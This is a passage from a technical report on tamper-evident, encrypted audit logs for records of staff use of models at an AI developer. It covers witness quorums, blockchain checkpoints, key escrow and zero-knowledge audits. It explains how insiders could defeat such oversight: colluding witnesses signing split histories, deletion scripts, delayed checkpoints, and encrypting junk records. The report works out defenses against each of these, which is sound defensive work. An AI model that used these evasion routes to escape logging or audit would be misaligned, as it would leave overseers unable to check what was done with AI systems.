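After a failed attempt, the log can retry a minute later, but the newest records stay unprotected in the meantime. Adding witnesses makes failures less likely. With ten witnesses, two of them dishonest, auditors should require seven signatures, which allows one of the eight honest witnesses to be offline. At 99% uptime, the failure rate when both dishonest witnesses refuse to sign falls from 4.9% to 0.27%.

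Computing is unlikely to limit the number of witnesses. Syta and colleagues collected signatures from 8,000 simulated witnesses in about two seconds. Finding even seven organizations that are willing, reliable and independent of each other is probably much harder.

### Witnesses in 2025 and 2026

Public witnesses already exist, though most are for testing. *Building a Transparent Keyserver* (Valsorda, December 2025) describes connecting a small key-lookup service, or keyserver, to them. Valsorda sent three lines of text to the Witness Network, which keeps an open list of logs that its member witnesses automatically accept for signing. Adding witnesses took 43 lines of code, out of fewer than 500 for the whole transparency system, and delayed each new checkpoint by less than a second.

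The keyserver's default policy requires signatures from two of three witnesses. The witnesses belong to TrustFabric (a team at Google), the VPN company Mullvad, and Geomys, Valsorda's company, which also operates the keyserver. Under the quorum rule, two of three is safe only if every witness is honest. If Geomys wanted to show two histories, its witness could sign both while TrustFabric's signed one and Mullvad's signed the other. This flaw is forgivable in a demonstration, but an AI developer could easily copy it. Under Mih's draft, a witness run by the log's own producer "confers no witnessed status".

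Valsorda also discusses a policy in which users need signatures from any three of ten witnesses, and says that those who monitor the log must then see signatures from at least eight. Three plus eight is more than ten, so the two groups must share at least one witness. If they share only one and that witness is dishonest, a split view is still possible. To tolerate one dishonest witness, the monitors would need nine signatures.

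Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes the ArmoredWitness, a small device with open hardware and software that runs a witness. Trusted volunteers around the world look after 15 of these devices, which makes it harder for an attacker to seize them all. However, according to the article, Google's TrustFabric team operates the network and is the only "reputational unit" behind it. Anyone worried that Google might be dishonest should therefore count the 15 devices as one witness under the quorum rule.

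As of April 2026, Google offered development and staging witnesses and was still preparing one for production. It told users not to rely on the development witness for any reason. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns of "decent odds of encountering bugs" and says that nobody is paged when it goes down. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* commits to supporting a testing witness until December 2029, longer than most.

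An AI developer could use these services to try out the software, but it would need contracts with production witnesses before anyone should depend on the result. More witnesses may become available if web certificates start to require them. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), an IETF draft, describes a new kind of certificate that carries signatures from outside parties who check the issuer's log. Some of these parties would also keep a copy of the log.

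### Publishing checkpoints on a blockchain

A company can also publish its checkpoints. Surety has done this in newspaper notices since the 1990s. A company can do it every few seconds on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy.

*Agent Flight Recorder* groups an AI agent's actions into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each batch, and hashes the tree's root together with the previous batch's result:

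R<sub>t</sub> = H(M<sub>t</sub>, R<sub>t−1</sub>)

M<sub>t</sub> is the root of batch t, and R<sub>t</sub> is the 32-byte value that goes on the blockchain. Each R<sub>t</sub> depends on all earlier batches, so replacing an old batch would change every later value. The prototype's designers forked a 10,000-event log at ten different positions. Their verifier detected none of the forks without the blockchain and all ten with it, a result that follows from the design, as in Nakrani's trials.

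Publishing 1,000 values, enough to cover 100,000 events, would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it, at the prices the designers assumed. At those rates, an AI developer publishing one checkpoint a minute would pay about $3.6 million a year on the main network or about $1,200 on the cheaper one, regardless of how many records each checkpoint covered.

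The main advantage of publishing checkpoints on a blockchain is that people in a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. It is also hard to bribe the people who run a blockchain or serve them with a court order. But the blockchain doesn't check that a new checkpoint is consistent with the last, so somebody has to check this separately. Verifiers must also know which account is the company's official one, because otherwise the company could publish a second history from another account. Many of the cheaper networks depend on a single operator to put transactions in order, and that operator could delay a checkpoint.

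The prototype's designers conclude that a blockchain is worth using when the parties have no agreed intermediary. If the parties have chosen auditors in advance, a log with witnesses or an ordinary timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. An AI developer with named regulators and auditors seems closer to the second situation. It might still publish a daily checkpoint on a blockchain in case several witnesses are dishonest. This would cost about $2,500 a year even on the main network.

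### What outsiders can prove after the log is gone

A company could destroy its log instead of falsifying it, and the outcome would then depend on what outsiders hold. A witness holds checkpoints. A custodian holds a full copy of the records, usually encrypted. An auditor has permission to read some or all of the records, and may have kept copies of some.

| Role | What it can prove if the company wipes everything | What it can't do |
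|---|---|---|
| Witness | That the log existed, how many records it had at each checkpoint, and that a substitute is false | Restore or describe a single record |
| Custodian | That its copy matches the last checkpoint it covers, record for record | Read the copy without the keys |
| Auditor | The content of any records it kept along with their inclusion proofs | Say anything about records it never opened |

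Suppose the leadership wipes the log when it reaches 50 million records and says that a storage failure destroyed it. The witnesses can prove that the company had signed for 50 million records and no longer has them, but they can't show that employee 2207's agent sent a query at 09:14:03 or what the query contained. A company might accept the scandal of losing the log if it expects the contents to be more damaging. Witnesses alone are enough only if the penalty for losing the log is comparable to the consequences of what it might reveal.

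Checking a copy of one record, found later on a laptop, against a witness's checkpoint requires the roughly 26 neighboring hashes that link the record to the root, and the company destroyed those with the tree. Valsorda's keyserver avoids this by giving users a single file with the inclusion proof and the signed checkpoint, which they can verify years later without the server. An AI developer's software could save such a file whenever an employee uses a model. Alternatively, an outsider could store the hash of every record. This would take up about 117 GB a year and let anyone verify a recovered record, without giving the outsider the records themselves.

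#### How a custodian keeps its copy honest

A company could send a custodian incomplete or altered files, and a custodian could claim to hold files that it had lost. *Transparency Log Mirrors*, a companion to the witness specification, addresses both problems. The custodian first accepts a new checkpoint after running the same checks as a witness. The company then uploads the records in packages of up to 256, each with a proof that its records belong under that checkpoint. The custodian signs only after it has verified and safely stored every record. Like a witness's signature, the custodian's means that the log is consistent, but it also means that a complete copy exists outside the company.

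The specification assumes public logs, so a developer would have to adapt it. A mirror normally lets anyone download its copy, which a custodian of staff queries can't do. The company would also have to build the tree from the encrypted records, so that the custodian could verify them without reading them. The upload format allows at most 65,535 bytes per record, which is enough for an average record of 20 kB, but the company would have to split up a long agent session.

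A mirror may delete old records only under an agreed retention policy, which can require it to keep them longer than the company does. A copy is useful only if somebody can decrypt it, so the company must not hold the only key.

### Who could serve, and what independence means

Payment and legal compulsion are the two obvious threats to an outsider's independence. Both matter more for some roles than for others.

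Running a witness costs so little that several organizations do it for free, so a witness doesn't need to depend on the developer's money. A custodian needs substantial storage and an auditor needs skilled staff, so the developer will probably pay for both. Audit firms know how to handle confidential records, but a firm that wants to keep a client has a reason to examine its records less closely. The developer could reduce this conflict of interest by paying into a fund managed by a regulator, with fees fixed for several years, and by giving up any right to dismiss an auditor early.

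An outside monitor can also fail by ignoring evidence. Treitz shows that a dishonest monitor could receive a false certificate and ignore it, and nobody could later tell that the monitor had received it. Treitz sketches a remedy in which the monitor signs a receipt for what it has seen. Auditors of an AI developer could do the same, so that they couldn't later deny having seen a particular record.

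Government institutes don't depend on the developer's fees, but they answer to a government. Forethought worries that heads of state, as well as executives, might use AI to seize power. A head of state might be able to command both the institute and the developer. A domestic audit firm or cloud provider would be little better able to resist a secret order. Syta and colleagues designed countersigning partly to guard against coerced keys, and they rely on a large, diverse group of witnesses to make coercing enough of them implausible.

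The quorum rule determines how diverse the witnesses must be. If auditors require signatures from five of seven witnesses, three that cooperate with the company are enough for a split view, because they can sign both histories while the other four divide two and two, giving each history five signatures. Three that refuse to sign can stop the log from getting any valid checkpoints. No government, owner or major funder should therefore have power over more than two of the seven. No cloud provider should host more than two either, since it could shut them down or perhaps copy their keys.

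Foreign organizations are the natural way to meet this condition. A developer or its government would probably object to sending the log abroad, even encrypted, but a checkpoint contains no secrets apart from the log's length. A sensible arrangement might have witnesses in four or five countries, two custodians in places the developer's government accepts, and a few auditors with security clearances.

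AI developers could also witness one another's logs. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that operators of certificate logs could do the same. Rival developers have little reason to cover for each other, and they already run reliable servers. But several of the largest are in the same country, and a witness at Google can't count toward the quorum for Google's own log.

The developer must not control the list of witnesses, whoever is on it. If it can replace one witness a year, it could have three friendly ones after three years. Meiklejohn and colleagues leave the question of how their protocol should handle a change of witnesses to future research. Until there is a better answer, an outside body should publish the list, and everyone who checks the log should use the same version.

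### The delay before a checkpoint leaves

Records newer than the last witnessed checkpoint have no outside protection. Mih calculates the length of this unprotected window as the interval between checkpoints plus the time witnesses take to respond. A one-minute interval leaves about 7,000 records exposed, and a one-second response adds only about 116 more.

The interval between checkpoints also limits backdating. An administrator can put any date on an invented record, but can't add it to the part of the log covered by a checkpoint that witnesses have already signed. If a record is dated March but first appears between two checkpoints in November, somebody added it in November.

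An insider can try to lengthen the time between checkpoints by causing an outage. Mih requires the company to declare a maximum interval in advance, so that a late checkpoint is a visible breach. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that an operator could also delay publication on purpose, and that someone must watch the schedule to detect this. For an AI developer, the witnesses could raise the alarm automatically after, say, three minutes without a checkpoint, and auditors could ask for the network records for every gap.

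Shorter intervals between checkpoints help most against people who decide to alter the log only after the fact. They help much less against an administrator who plans ahead, because a script that deletes each of the administrator's own records within a second of its arrival would work as well with one-minute checkpoints as with hourly ones.

The system can stop such a script only by withholding the result until witnesses have signed for the record. Valsorda's keyserver, for example, publishes a new key only after a witnessed checkpoint covers it. An AI developer could likewise hold back a model's answer until a witnessed checkpoint covers the record of the query, so that a user whose record disappeared would get no answer. With a checkpoint every second, this would add perhaps two seconds to each query. Most staff would find that delay irritating for routine coding, but it seems acceptable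 for models without safety filters, and nobody would notice it at the start of a 36-hour training job.

The drawback is that three unavailable witnesses out of seven could then stop the work. The company would want an emergency override, which an insider might try to misuse. One solution is to require an outside auditor to approve each override and to limit it to a few hours.

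## Encrypted logs and who can open them

A custodian can preserve encrypted records without being able to read them, but someone must be able to read them during an investigation. The company has to decide who that will be before it writes the first record, because the encryption key determines who can open it.

Staff prompts should be encrypted because they contain trade secrets, unfixed security flaws and personal matters. *Building an Encrypted and Searchable Audit Log* (Waters, Balfanz and colleagues, 2004) gives a less obvious reason for encryption. If a database's log includes query results, anyone who can read the log can get data from the database without passing its access controls. An AI developer's log similarly contains the answers of models without safety filters. An employee with no permission to use such a model could look up what it had told somebody else about building a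 weapon.

### A fresh key for every record

The basic design combines encryption with the Merkle tree:

1. The logging server picks a new random key and encrypts the record with it.
2. It encrypts that key with a public key whose private half belongs to outside parties. The result is a wrapped key. Giving outsiders the power to decrypt under agreed conditions is called escrow.
3. It hashes the encrypted record and the wrapped key, and adds the two hashes to the tree as one leaf.
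4. It erases the random key.

Because the hashes cover encrypted text, as they do in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, an auditor can recompute the root from all 200 GB of a day's log without learning anything about what staff typed. This removes the main objection to full audits. The leaf also has to cover the wrapped key, because otherwise an administrator could replace it with one that does not decrypt the entry, and the log would still pass every check.

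A wrapped key takes about 80 bytes with the usual methods. Outsiders may store these records for a decade, so the developer should probably use quantum-resistant encryption, which raises the size to around 1.1 kB. That adds 11 GB a day to the illustrative log, or less than 6%.

The company's own software also has to review recent records. MIT's *Recitation 25*, a set of teaching notes, explains escrow as encrypting the same one-time key twice, for two different readers. A developer could encrypt one copy of the key for the outside escrow holders and another for its review software, then destroy the software's private key after 90 days. After that, no one could read an old record without the escrow holders.

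Encrypting the logs stops an administrator from browsing last year's queries, but the company's leadership controls the logging server and can still copy every prompt before the server encrypts it.

### Splitting the escrow key

A single escrow holder could lose the key, sell it or refuse to use it. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides a key among several holders so that any group of a chosen size can recover it and smaller groups learn nothing about it.

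Suppose the secret is 7 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17. The person dealing the shares picks two random numbers, here 3 and 5, and forms

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x<sup>2</sup>

| Holder | Calculation | Share (remainder after division by 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 3 + 5 = 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 7 + 6 + 20 = 33 | 16 |
| 3 | 7 + 9 + 45 = 61 | 10 |
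| 4 | 7 + 12 + 80 = 99 | 14 |
| 5 | 7 + 15 + 125 = 147 | 11 |

The secret is f(0), and three points are enough to determine a curve of this kind. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can compute

f(0) = 3 × 15 − 3 × 16 + 10 = 7

Other groups of three use different multipliers. For holders 1, 3 and 5, the multipliers are 4, 3 and 11, which gives 60 + 30 + 121 = 211, and the remainder is again 7.

Together, holders 1 and 2 can work out only that the secret is 45 − 48 plus holder 3's share. If that share is 10, the secret is 7, and if it is 11, the secret is 8. Each of the 17 possible shares gives a different secret, and all are equally likely, so the two holders learn nothing about the secret by combining their shares. Real systems use the same method with numbers about 77 digits long.

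Anyone who splits a decryption key into shares knows the whole key, and so does anyone who reassembles it. The holders can avoid both problems by generating the key jointly, so that nobody ever has all of it, and by applying their shares to one record's wrapped key at a time. Each holder returns a partial result, and three partial results open only that record.

#### How many holders must agree

If t of n holders are enough to open a record, then t dishonest holders can open one secretly, and n − t + 1 can block an opening by refusing. Suppose the leadership might win over b holders and another v might lose their keys or go out of business. The threshold then has to satisfy

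t > b and n − t ≥ b + v

With b = 2 and v = 1, the smallest arrangement that works is three of six.

| Rule | Holders needed to open a record secretly | Holders needed to block an opening |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 of 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 of 6 | 5 | 2 |

The International Association for Cryptologic Research required all three trustees' private keys to decrypt the result of its 2025 election, so that no two trustees could collude. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that one trustee, the cryptographer Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his key, and nobody could decrypt the result. According to DIGIT, the association responded by adopting a threshold of two out of three and written procedures for trustees. Anyone designing an escrow arrangement to last ten years should expect lost keys, since a professional cryptographer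 lost one during a single election.

An AI developer's leadership can read prompts before the server encrypts them, so it probably has more to gain from blocking others from opening the logs than from opening them secretly. This favors requiring only a small number of keyholders to open the logs. The company will want to require more, because any group large enough to open the logs can read its research. That is a reasonable worry if some keyholders are foreign or have ties to competitors.

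A holder who wants to help the leadership can claim to have lost their share of the key. Regular drills would make this harder. If the holders jointly opened a test record every month, they would discover a lost share while the others could still replace it, and a share reported lost the week after an investigation began would look suspicious.

### Searching for one keyword

An investigator who wants every query employee 2207 made in November doesn't know which records to request, and decrypting the whole log to find them would expose everyone else's queries. Waters and colleagues solved this with identity-based encryption, in which any text can serve as a public key. An "escrow agent" holds a master secret and can compute the matching private key for any text.

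For the sample query, the logging server might choose the keywords "user: 2207", "model: build 31" and "filters: on". Labels such as "user" distinguish queries by a person from queries that mention that person. For each keyword, the server encrypts a fixed marker and the record's one-time key, using the keyword as the public key, and stores the result beside the record as a tag.

An investigator then asks the escrow agent for the private key to "user: 2207" and tries to decrypt every tag in the log with it. If the result begins with the marker, the rest is the key to that record. Otherwise, the investigator learns only that the tag doesn't match. The tags don't reveal their keywords, and an investigator who holds many keyword keys can't use them to compute another.

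Waters and colleagues also describe a faster version in which each logging server holds its own secret. They advise against it because an intruder who stole the secret could search that server's log for anything. In the identity-based version, the server holds only public information.

The private key for a keyword w is

d<sub>w</sub> = s × H(w)

where s is the master secret and H(w) is a point on an elliptic curve that anyone can compute from the keyword. This formula lets several holders share the agent's role. Each multiplies H(w) by a share of s, and the investigator combines the results with multipliers like the 3, −3 and 1 above.

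On a 2.8 GHz processor of the time, the server needed 5 milliseconds for each keyword it had used before and 180 milliseconds for each new one. If each record had ten previously used keywords, the illustrative developer would need about six such processors to keep up. Searching is the bigger problem because, at 81 milliseconds per record, one processor would take more than nine days to search a single day's log.

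Waters and colleagues propose grouping records into blocks with one index each, but had not built it. With one-minute blocks, the slow step would take about 12 hours for a full year. The length of each index entry would give observers a rough idea of how often its keyword occurs in that block.

The search finds only keywords the software assigned when it wrote the record. Employee numbers, job numbers and filter settings should work well as keywords. Subject matter is harder to search for, since an insider planning a theft can avoid the obvious words. A large quantum computer would also break the underlying encryption scheme.

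A key for the keyword "user: 2207" opens all of that person's records, past and future. *Time-Scoped Searching of Encrypted Audit Logs* (2004) describes a scheme for delegating searches over limited periods to an investigator whom the log's owner doesn't trust. A simpler remedy is to put the month into the keyword, so that each key opens only one month of a person's records.

Waters and colleagues also suggest leaving the record's key out of the tags, so that a search shows which records match but the investigator has to ask again to open each one. *System and Method for Secure Review of Audit Logs* (Yavuz, 2017), a patent application, similarly lets the auditor verify and search the log but requires a "key generation center" to decrypt what the search finds. That center also creates the logging machine's other keys, including the one that authenticates records, so a dishonest center could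 forge the log as well as open it.

### Hiding names in an index

For routine lookups, a developer could label each record by employee and let auditors sort by that label. Using employee numbers as the labels would reveal everyone's identity. Hashing the numbers barely helps, because anyone could hash all 5,000 in well under a second and match the results to the labels.

Valsorda faced this problem with email addresses in the keyserver's public log and used a verifiable random function, which works like a hash with two keys. Only the holder of the private key can compute the output for a given name, but anyone with the public key can check a proof that the output is correct. Each name has exactly one valid output.

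An auditor investigating employee 2207 would ask the key's holder for the function's output for that employee and its proof, then collect every record labeled with that output. The holder can't hide records by supplying a different label, because the proof would fail. It can refuse to answer, but the auditor would notice. The function doesn't prove that the server put the right label on each record.

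Labels are much faster to search than encrypted tags, but an employee's label is the same in every entry. Somebody who stole the index could see that one unnamed person made 9,000 queries on a Sunday night, and might guess who it was. Computing the label from the employee number and the month would give each person a new label every month, which would limit how much of their activity a thief could link together.

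If a user leaves the keyserver, Valsorda's software stops giving out the output for that address. The entries remain in the log, but only people who saved the output earlier can connect them to the person.

### Openings that leave a trace

Escrow holders might also misuse their power, and neither the company nor its staff would normally find out. Ryan (2017) begins *Making Decryption Accountable* with a family example. When going out for the evening as a teenager, Ryan would leave a sealed envelope at home with details of the evening's plans. Ryan's parents could open it if their child didn't come home, but Ryan would be able to tell if they had opened it.

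The digital version puts the decryption key inside a hardware device that never releases it. The device remembers the latest root of a Merkle-tree log of decryption requests. To open a record:

1. The holder adds the request to the log and obtains the new root.
2. The holder gives the device the request, the new root, an inclusion proof for the request, and a consistency proof from the root the device remembers.
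3. The device checks both proofs, decrypts the record and stores the new root.

Anyone who reads the request log can then see that encrypted records were opened. But the log's operator could show the device one log and everyone else another. Gossip doesn't solve this, because the device can't reliably take part in it. Ryan proposes having the device sign its current root together with a value nobody could have predicted, such as the date and that day's closing figure from a stock exchange. Users then compare the signed root with their own view of the log. A developer that already has witnesses could instead program the device to accept only roots that enough of them have signed.

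Ryan leaves open how much the request log should reveal. If it contains a hash of the encrypted record, whoever created that record can see that somebody opened it. An employee under investigation could therefore keep the hashes of their past queries and watch the log for them. The log could instead contain a value that nobody can match to a record, which would reveal only the number of openings.

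*Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (2021) suggests a compromise for police access to messages. The service provider gives an oversight board a copy of every warrant it accepts and tells the board who the matching log entry is about. Each entry also has an expiry date. An AI developer could immediately publish how many times logs have been opened, give a board the details, and inform the employee concerned once the case closes.

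Anyone who breaks into the device can open records without leaving a trace, so it matters who builds it. Ryan suggests having it built by an international coalition of companies with reputations to protect. Combining the device with secret sharing would also help. If each escrow holder kept a share in a device from a different manufacturer, an attacker would have to break into at least three devices to open a record undetected.

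### When the company encrypts junk

Encryption gives a dishonest company a new way to falsify the log. The server can encrypt random data or an invented harmless query in place of the real one. The hashes will still be correct, the witnesses will sign, and the custodian will preserve the false entry.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) acknowledges the same limit in *NovaFabric*, a system for recording what AI agents do. If the holder of a genuine key signs a false record, no later check will detect that it is false, even though the system uses trusted timestamps and a Merkle-tree log.

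One countermeasure is for an auditor to pick random records after the checkpoint is published and have the escrow holders decrypt them. If 1% of the records are junk, opening 459 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one, by the same formula as for missing records. If the company falsifies only 50 records in a day of 10 million, the chance falls to about 0.2%. A plausible invented query would also look normal when opened. Every opening exposes an innocent person's prompt, although software could do most of the checking and show a human only the records that fail.

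The other countermeasure is to control the program that encrypts the logs. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The processor signs a hash of the program with a key that its manufacturer has certified, and an auditor checks that the hash matches that of a program the auditor has inspected. The inspected program must include the correct escrow public key, since otherwise the company could supply its own key and the outside holders would be unable to decrypt the logs.

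The enclave must also sit between the employee and the model. Otherwise, the company could send the real query to the model and a harmless fake to the enclave, which would encrypt the fake for the log.

| What the company does | Sampled openings | Encryption in an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Fills 1% of records with random data | 459 openings find it with 99% probability | The inspected program won't do it |
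| Replaces one query with an invented one | Very unlikely to find it | Prevents it, if queries can reach the model only through the enclave |
| Extracts the enclave's signing key | Finds large-scale junk only | Gives no warning |

An enclave therefore protects a single record much better, provided that its hardware can resist a company that physically possesses the machine. Seyedkazemi Ardebili lists this kind of hardware proof among the things NovaFabric lacks. A developer that uses an enclave should still sample some openings, because sampling is the only check in the table that would reveal large-scale falsification if the enclave failed.

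### Deleting a record by destroying its key

An employee who has asked a model about a medical problem may have a legal right to have the record erased, even if it is in locked storage and outside custodians have copies. If nobody can unwrap the record's key, every copy of the encrypted text is unreadable. As with erased text in aiAuthZ, the hash remains and every proof still works. Nobody can use the hash to confirm a guess at the wording, because it covers text encrypted with a random key.

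Deleting a record's wrapped key should satisfy most duties to delete, though the company's lawyers would want to consider whether the remaining timestamp and label count as personal data. This method works only if the wrapped keys are stored apart from the locked records. Each escrow holder could keep a full set of wrapped keys, about 4 TB a year for the illustrative developer. To erase one record, every holder deletes that record's wrapped key, and the company deletes any copy made for its review software. A holder who secretly keeps the wrapped key still can't open the record unless enough other holders help.

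To make old logs unreadable on a regular schedule, the developer could use a new escrow key each quarter and have the holders erase their shares of it when the retention period ends. Under a three-of-six rule, at least four holders need to erase their shares, because the two that might remain reveal nothing about the key.

Key holders who can erase records for privacy could also destroy evidence without knowing it. An executive could ask them to erase a record on privacy grounds, and they couldn't tell from the encrypted text whether it concerned an illness or a theft of model weights. The log would still be consistent after the erasure.

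To reduce this risk, the company should log each deletion request with a reason and then wait, perhaps for 30 days. During that time an auditor could open the record, or a sample of the records if there are many requests. The holders should refuse any request that involves an open investigation. Every holder has to delete the wrapped key, so one suspicious holder can preserve the evidence by refusing. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) goes further and includes "accountable deletion" in a cryptographic protocol for secret records that the public can audit.

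Deleting keys on request also makes accidental losses harder to judge. Valsorda's keyserver logs only hashes, and it saves the original data before logging each hash because outsiders couldn't distinguish a lost original from one the operator was refusing to show. If an escrow holder's disk failed, a missing wrapped key with no matching deletion request would look just as suspicious.

### The case against key escrow

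Many security experts distrust escrow of any kind. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), the best-known statement of their case, argues against demands by US and British leaders for guaranteed access to encrypted messages. According to MIT's notes, the paper influenced the Obama administration's decision not to pursue such access.

The paper makes three general objections to key escrow. Modern systems delete decryption keys right after use so that a later theft reveals little, whereas escrow would require keeping them. Escrow also adds complexity, which tends to create security flaws, and this could affect the work of hundreds of thousands of developers. Finally, the stored keys become a target for theft. The paper cites the theft of data on many agencies' staff from the US Office of Personnel Management, and the Chinese agents who broke into Google's database of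 surveillance targets.

An earlier report by much the same group, *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998), helps show how much of this applies to a company's own log. It traced much of the danger to three government requirements: access without the user's knowledge, escrow for all encryption everywhere, and decryption at any hour in close to real time. A business that wants to recover its own stored data needs none of these. The report suggests that it could keep its backup keys in a bank's safe deposit box.

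An AI developer's log is closer to the business case on all three points. Staff know that the company records their queries, the system covers one organization, and an investigation into past queries can usually wait a day or two. That delay lets the key holders keep their shares offline and in different cities. The 2015 paper says that police demands for speed would rule out these precautions.

A business that backs up its own keys trusts itself to hold them, but this log needs outside holders because the developer's leadership might be the problem. The developer therefore takes on the risks of third-party escrow, including corrupt employees at a holder's office and governments that compel holders within their borders to cooperate. The log would also be valuable enough that a foreign intelligence service would probably spend heavily to get the keys.

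Quarterly keys limit a single theft to three months of records, and offline shares make the theft harder. The company can also decide to keep some content out of escrow entirely. It might give the outside holders access to records of who used which model and when, and keep the text of the most hazardous answers under a separate key with a higher threshold. Investigations into those answers may be the most important kind, but they would then be the easiest to block.

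## Auditing a log without reading it

Opening an encrypted record shows somebody what an employee typed, however strict the escrow rule. Many audits don't need that. The company and the auditor can agree on a question in advance, and the auditor then learns the answer and nothing else about the log. An AI developer's auditor might ask:

1. Did every compute job above 10,000 accelerator-hours have two approvals?
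2. How many queries last month used a model without safety filters, and how many people made them?
3. Did any job use model weights whose fingerprint isn't in the company's register of models?

Sample job 90,412 used 18,432 accelerator-hours and had one approver, so the answer to the first question is no. The auditor can learn this without finding out what the job was training.

The company can answer such questions with cryptographic proofs, without disclosing the records. Alternatively, a program can analyze the records inside an enclave and output only the result.

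### Proving a count

A commitment is a number that the company publishes to hide a value while preventing itself from later claiming a different one. The company can make a simple commitment by hashing the value together with a long random number, which stops people from guessing short values such as "on" or "off". To open the commitment, the company reveals the value and the random number.

Pedersen commitments, named after a cryptographer, can also be added up. In a toy version, the company commits to a value v with a random number r by computing

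C = 2<sup>v</sup> × 3<sup>r</sup>

and keeping the remainder after division by 23. Suppose a log holds three queries, each with a flag that is 1 if the safety filters were off.

| Query | Flag | Random number | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 × 9 = 18 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 × 729, which leaves 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

The auditor multiplies the three commitments and gets 1,728, which leaves 3. The company reveals only the sum of the flags, 2, and the sum of the random numbers, 9. The auditor checks that 2<sup>2</sup> × 3<sup>9</sup> also leaves 3, and now knows that two queries used an unfiltered model, but not which two. (Real systems use enormous numbers. With these small ones, the company could notice that 3<sup>7</sup> leaves 2 and open a commitment to any value it liked.)

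A dishonest company could cancel out a query by giving another one a flag of −1. So the company must also prove that every flag is 0 or 1, without revealing which.

Counting the people is harder, because the auditor has to recognize when two queries came from the same person. If the records include a monthly label for each employee, the auditor can count the different labels, but will also see how many queries each unnamed person made.

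### Proving a match without naming it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For the third question, the company wants to prove that a job's weights are in the register without revealing which model they belong to. Suppose the register holds the commitments 16, 9 and 6, made from the fingerprints 5, 8 and 2. The job's record holds the commitment 18, also made from the fingerprint 5.

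1. The company disguises the register. It multiplies each commitment by a random power of 3, which changes the commitment but not the value inside, and shuffles the results. Here it gets 12, 3 and 2.
2. The auditor tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the company reveals the shuffle and the powers of 3, and the auditor checks that the new list is a faithful copy of the register.
4. On tails, the company points to the 2 and shows that 2 × 3<sup>2</sup> = 18, the job's commitment. Two commitments that differ only by a power of 3 hold the same value.
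5. They repeat this with a new disguise each time.

If the job used unregistered weights, the company could put the weights' fingerprint in the disguised list and pass on tails, or copy the register faithfully and pass on heads. It can't do both, so each round has an even chance of exposing it. Its chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million. The auditor never sees both the shuffle and the match for the same list, so never learns which model the job used.

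Software can replace the coin with the digits of a hash and use more rounds, so the company can publish one proof that anyone can check later.

### Secret surveillance orders

Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a system of this kind for US courts. Law enforcement agencies can use a court order to get a person's data from a technology company. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests for data from US agencies, covering 57,392 accounts. Judges often seal the court orders, and companies are often not allowed to tell the person. Some judges forget to unseal orders when the seal expires. Some officials also abuse the process. In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

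In the proposed system, everyone involved posts to a public append-only ledger:

1. A judge who approves an order posts a commitment to it, along with the date the seal expires.
2. The agency posts a commitment to the request it sends the company, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the judge's order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof that it supplied only what the order covers.
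4. Once the seal expires, members of the public can ask the judge to open the commitment.

A forged order would have no judge's commitment behind it, so the prosecutor couldn't have produced a valid proof. If linking a request to a particular order would reveal too much, the agency can prove that the request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders, much as in the register example.

#### Totals that no single party knows

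The courts could also use a method called secure multiparty computation to publish statistics without any court revealing its own figures. A single AI developer doesn't need this because it already knows its own totals, but several developers could use it to report a combined figure without revealing their own figures to rivals.

Suppose three developers want to publish their total number of unfiltered queries. Each splits its count into three random shares whose sum, ignoring the thousands, equals the count. It then sends each share to a server run by a different organization.

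| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Secret count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 310 | 512 | 218 | 40 |
| Developer B | 731 | 109 | 185 | 25 |
| Developer C | 64 | 822 | 124 | 10 |
| Total, ignoring thousands | 105 | 443 | 527 | 75 |

The servers publish only their totals, which add up to 1,075, or 75 after dropping the thousands. All three servers would have to collude to discover one developer's count. In the court system, each judge would send shares to 12 servers, one for each federal appeals circuit. The servers can also compute other statistics, such as how many courts issued more than ten orders for Google data.

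#### What it cost

Frankle and colleagues tested the system on a computer with 16 processor cores, simulating the judges.

| Operation | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Size of one proof | 287 bytes |
| Making a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking that two commitments match | A few milliseconds |
| Checking a match with one of 1,000 commitments | 338 milliseconds |
| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges, once the servers have the shares | Under 20 seconds |

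Counting how many judges exceeded a limit was much slower and took tens of minutes in the larger tests. The proofs also need a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the random numbers from it could forge proofs of false statements. The paper suggests that several institutions run the setup jointly, so that one honest participant is enough to prevent this. MIT News reported that the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges.

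#### Three institutions or one

The court system has a protection that an AI developer lacks, because judges, agencies and companies are independent of one another, and a company that receives an unlogged request can report it. Frankle and colleagues trust judges to post their orders honestly, and concede that an agency and a company acting together could post nothing at all.

At an AI developer, the people who approve, run and log a job all work for the same leadership. The leadership could have two loyal managers approve any job, then publish a valid proof that every large job had two approvals. Checking for two approvals is therefore much more useful if one has to come from someone the leadership can't dismiss.

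The developer may also want to hide its rules, such as the job size that triggers a second approval. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* applies zero-knowledge proofs to this problem in government, where the law an agency must follow may be secret.

### A reader inside an enclave

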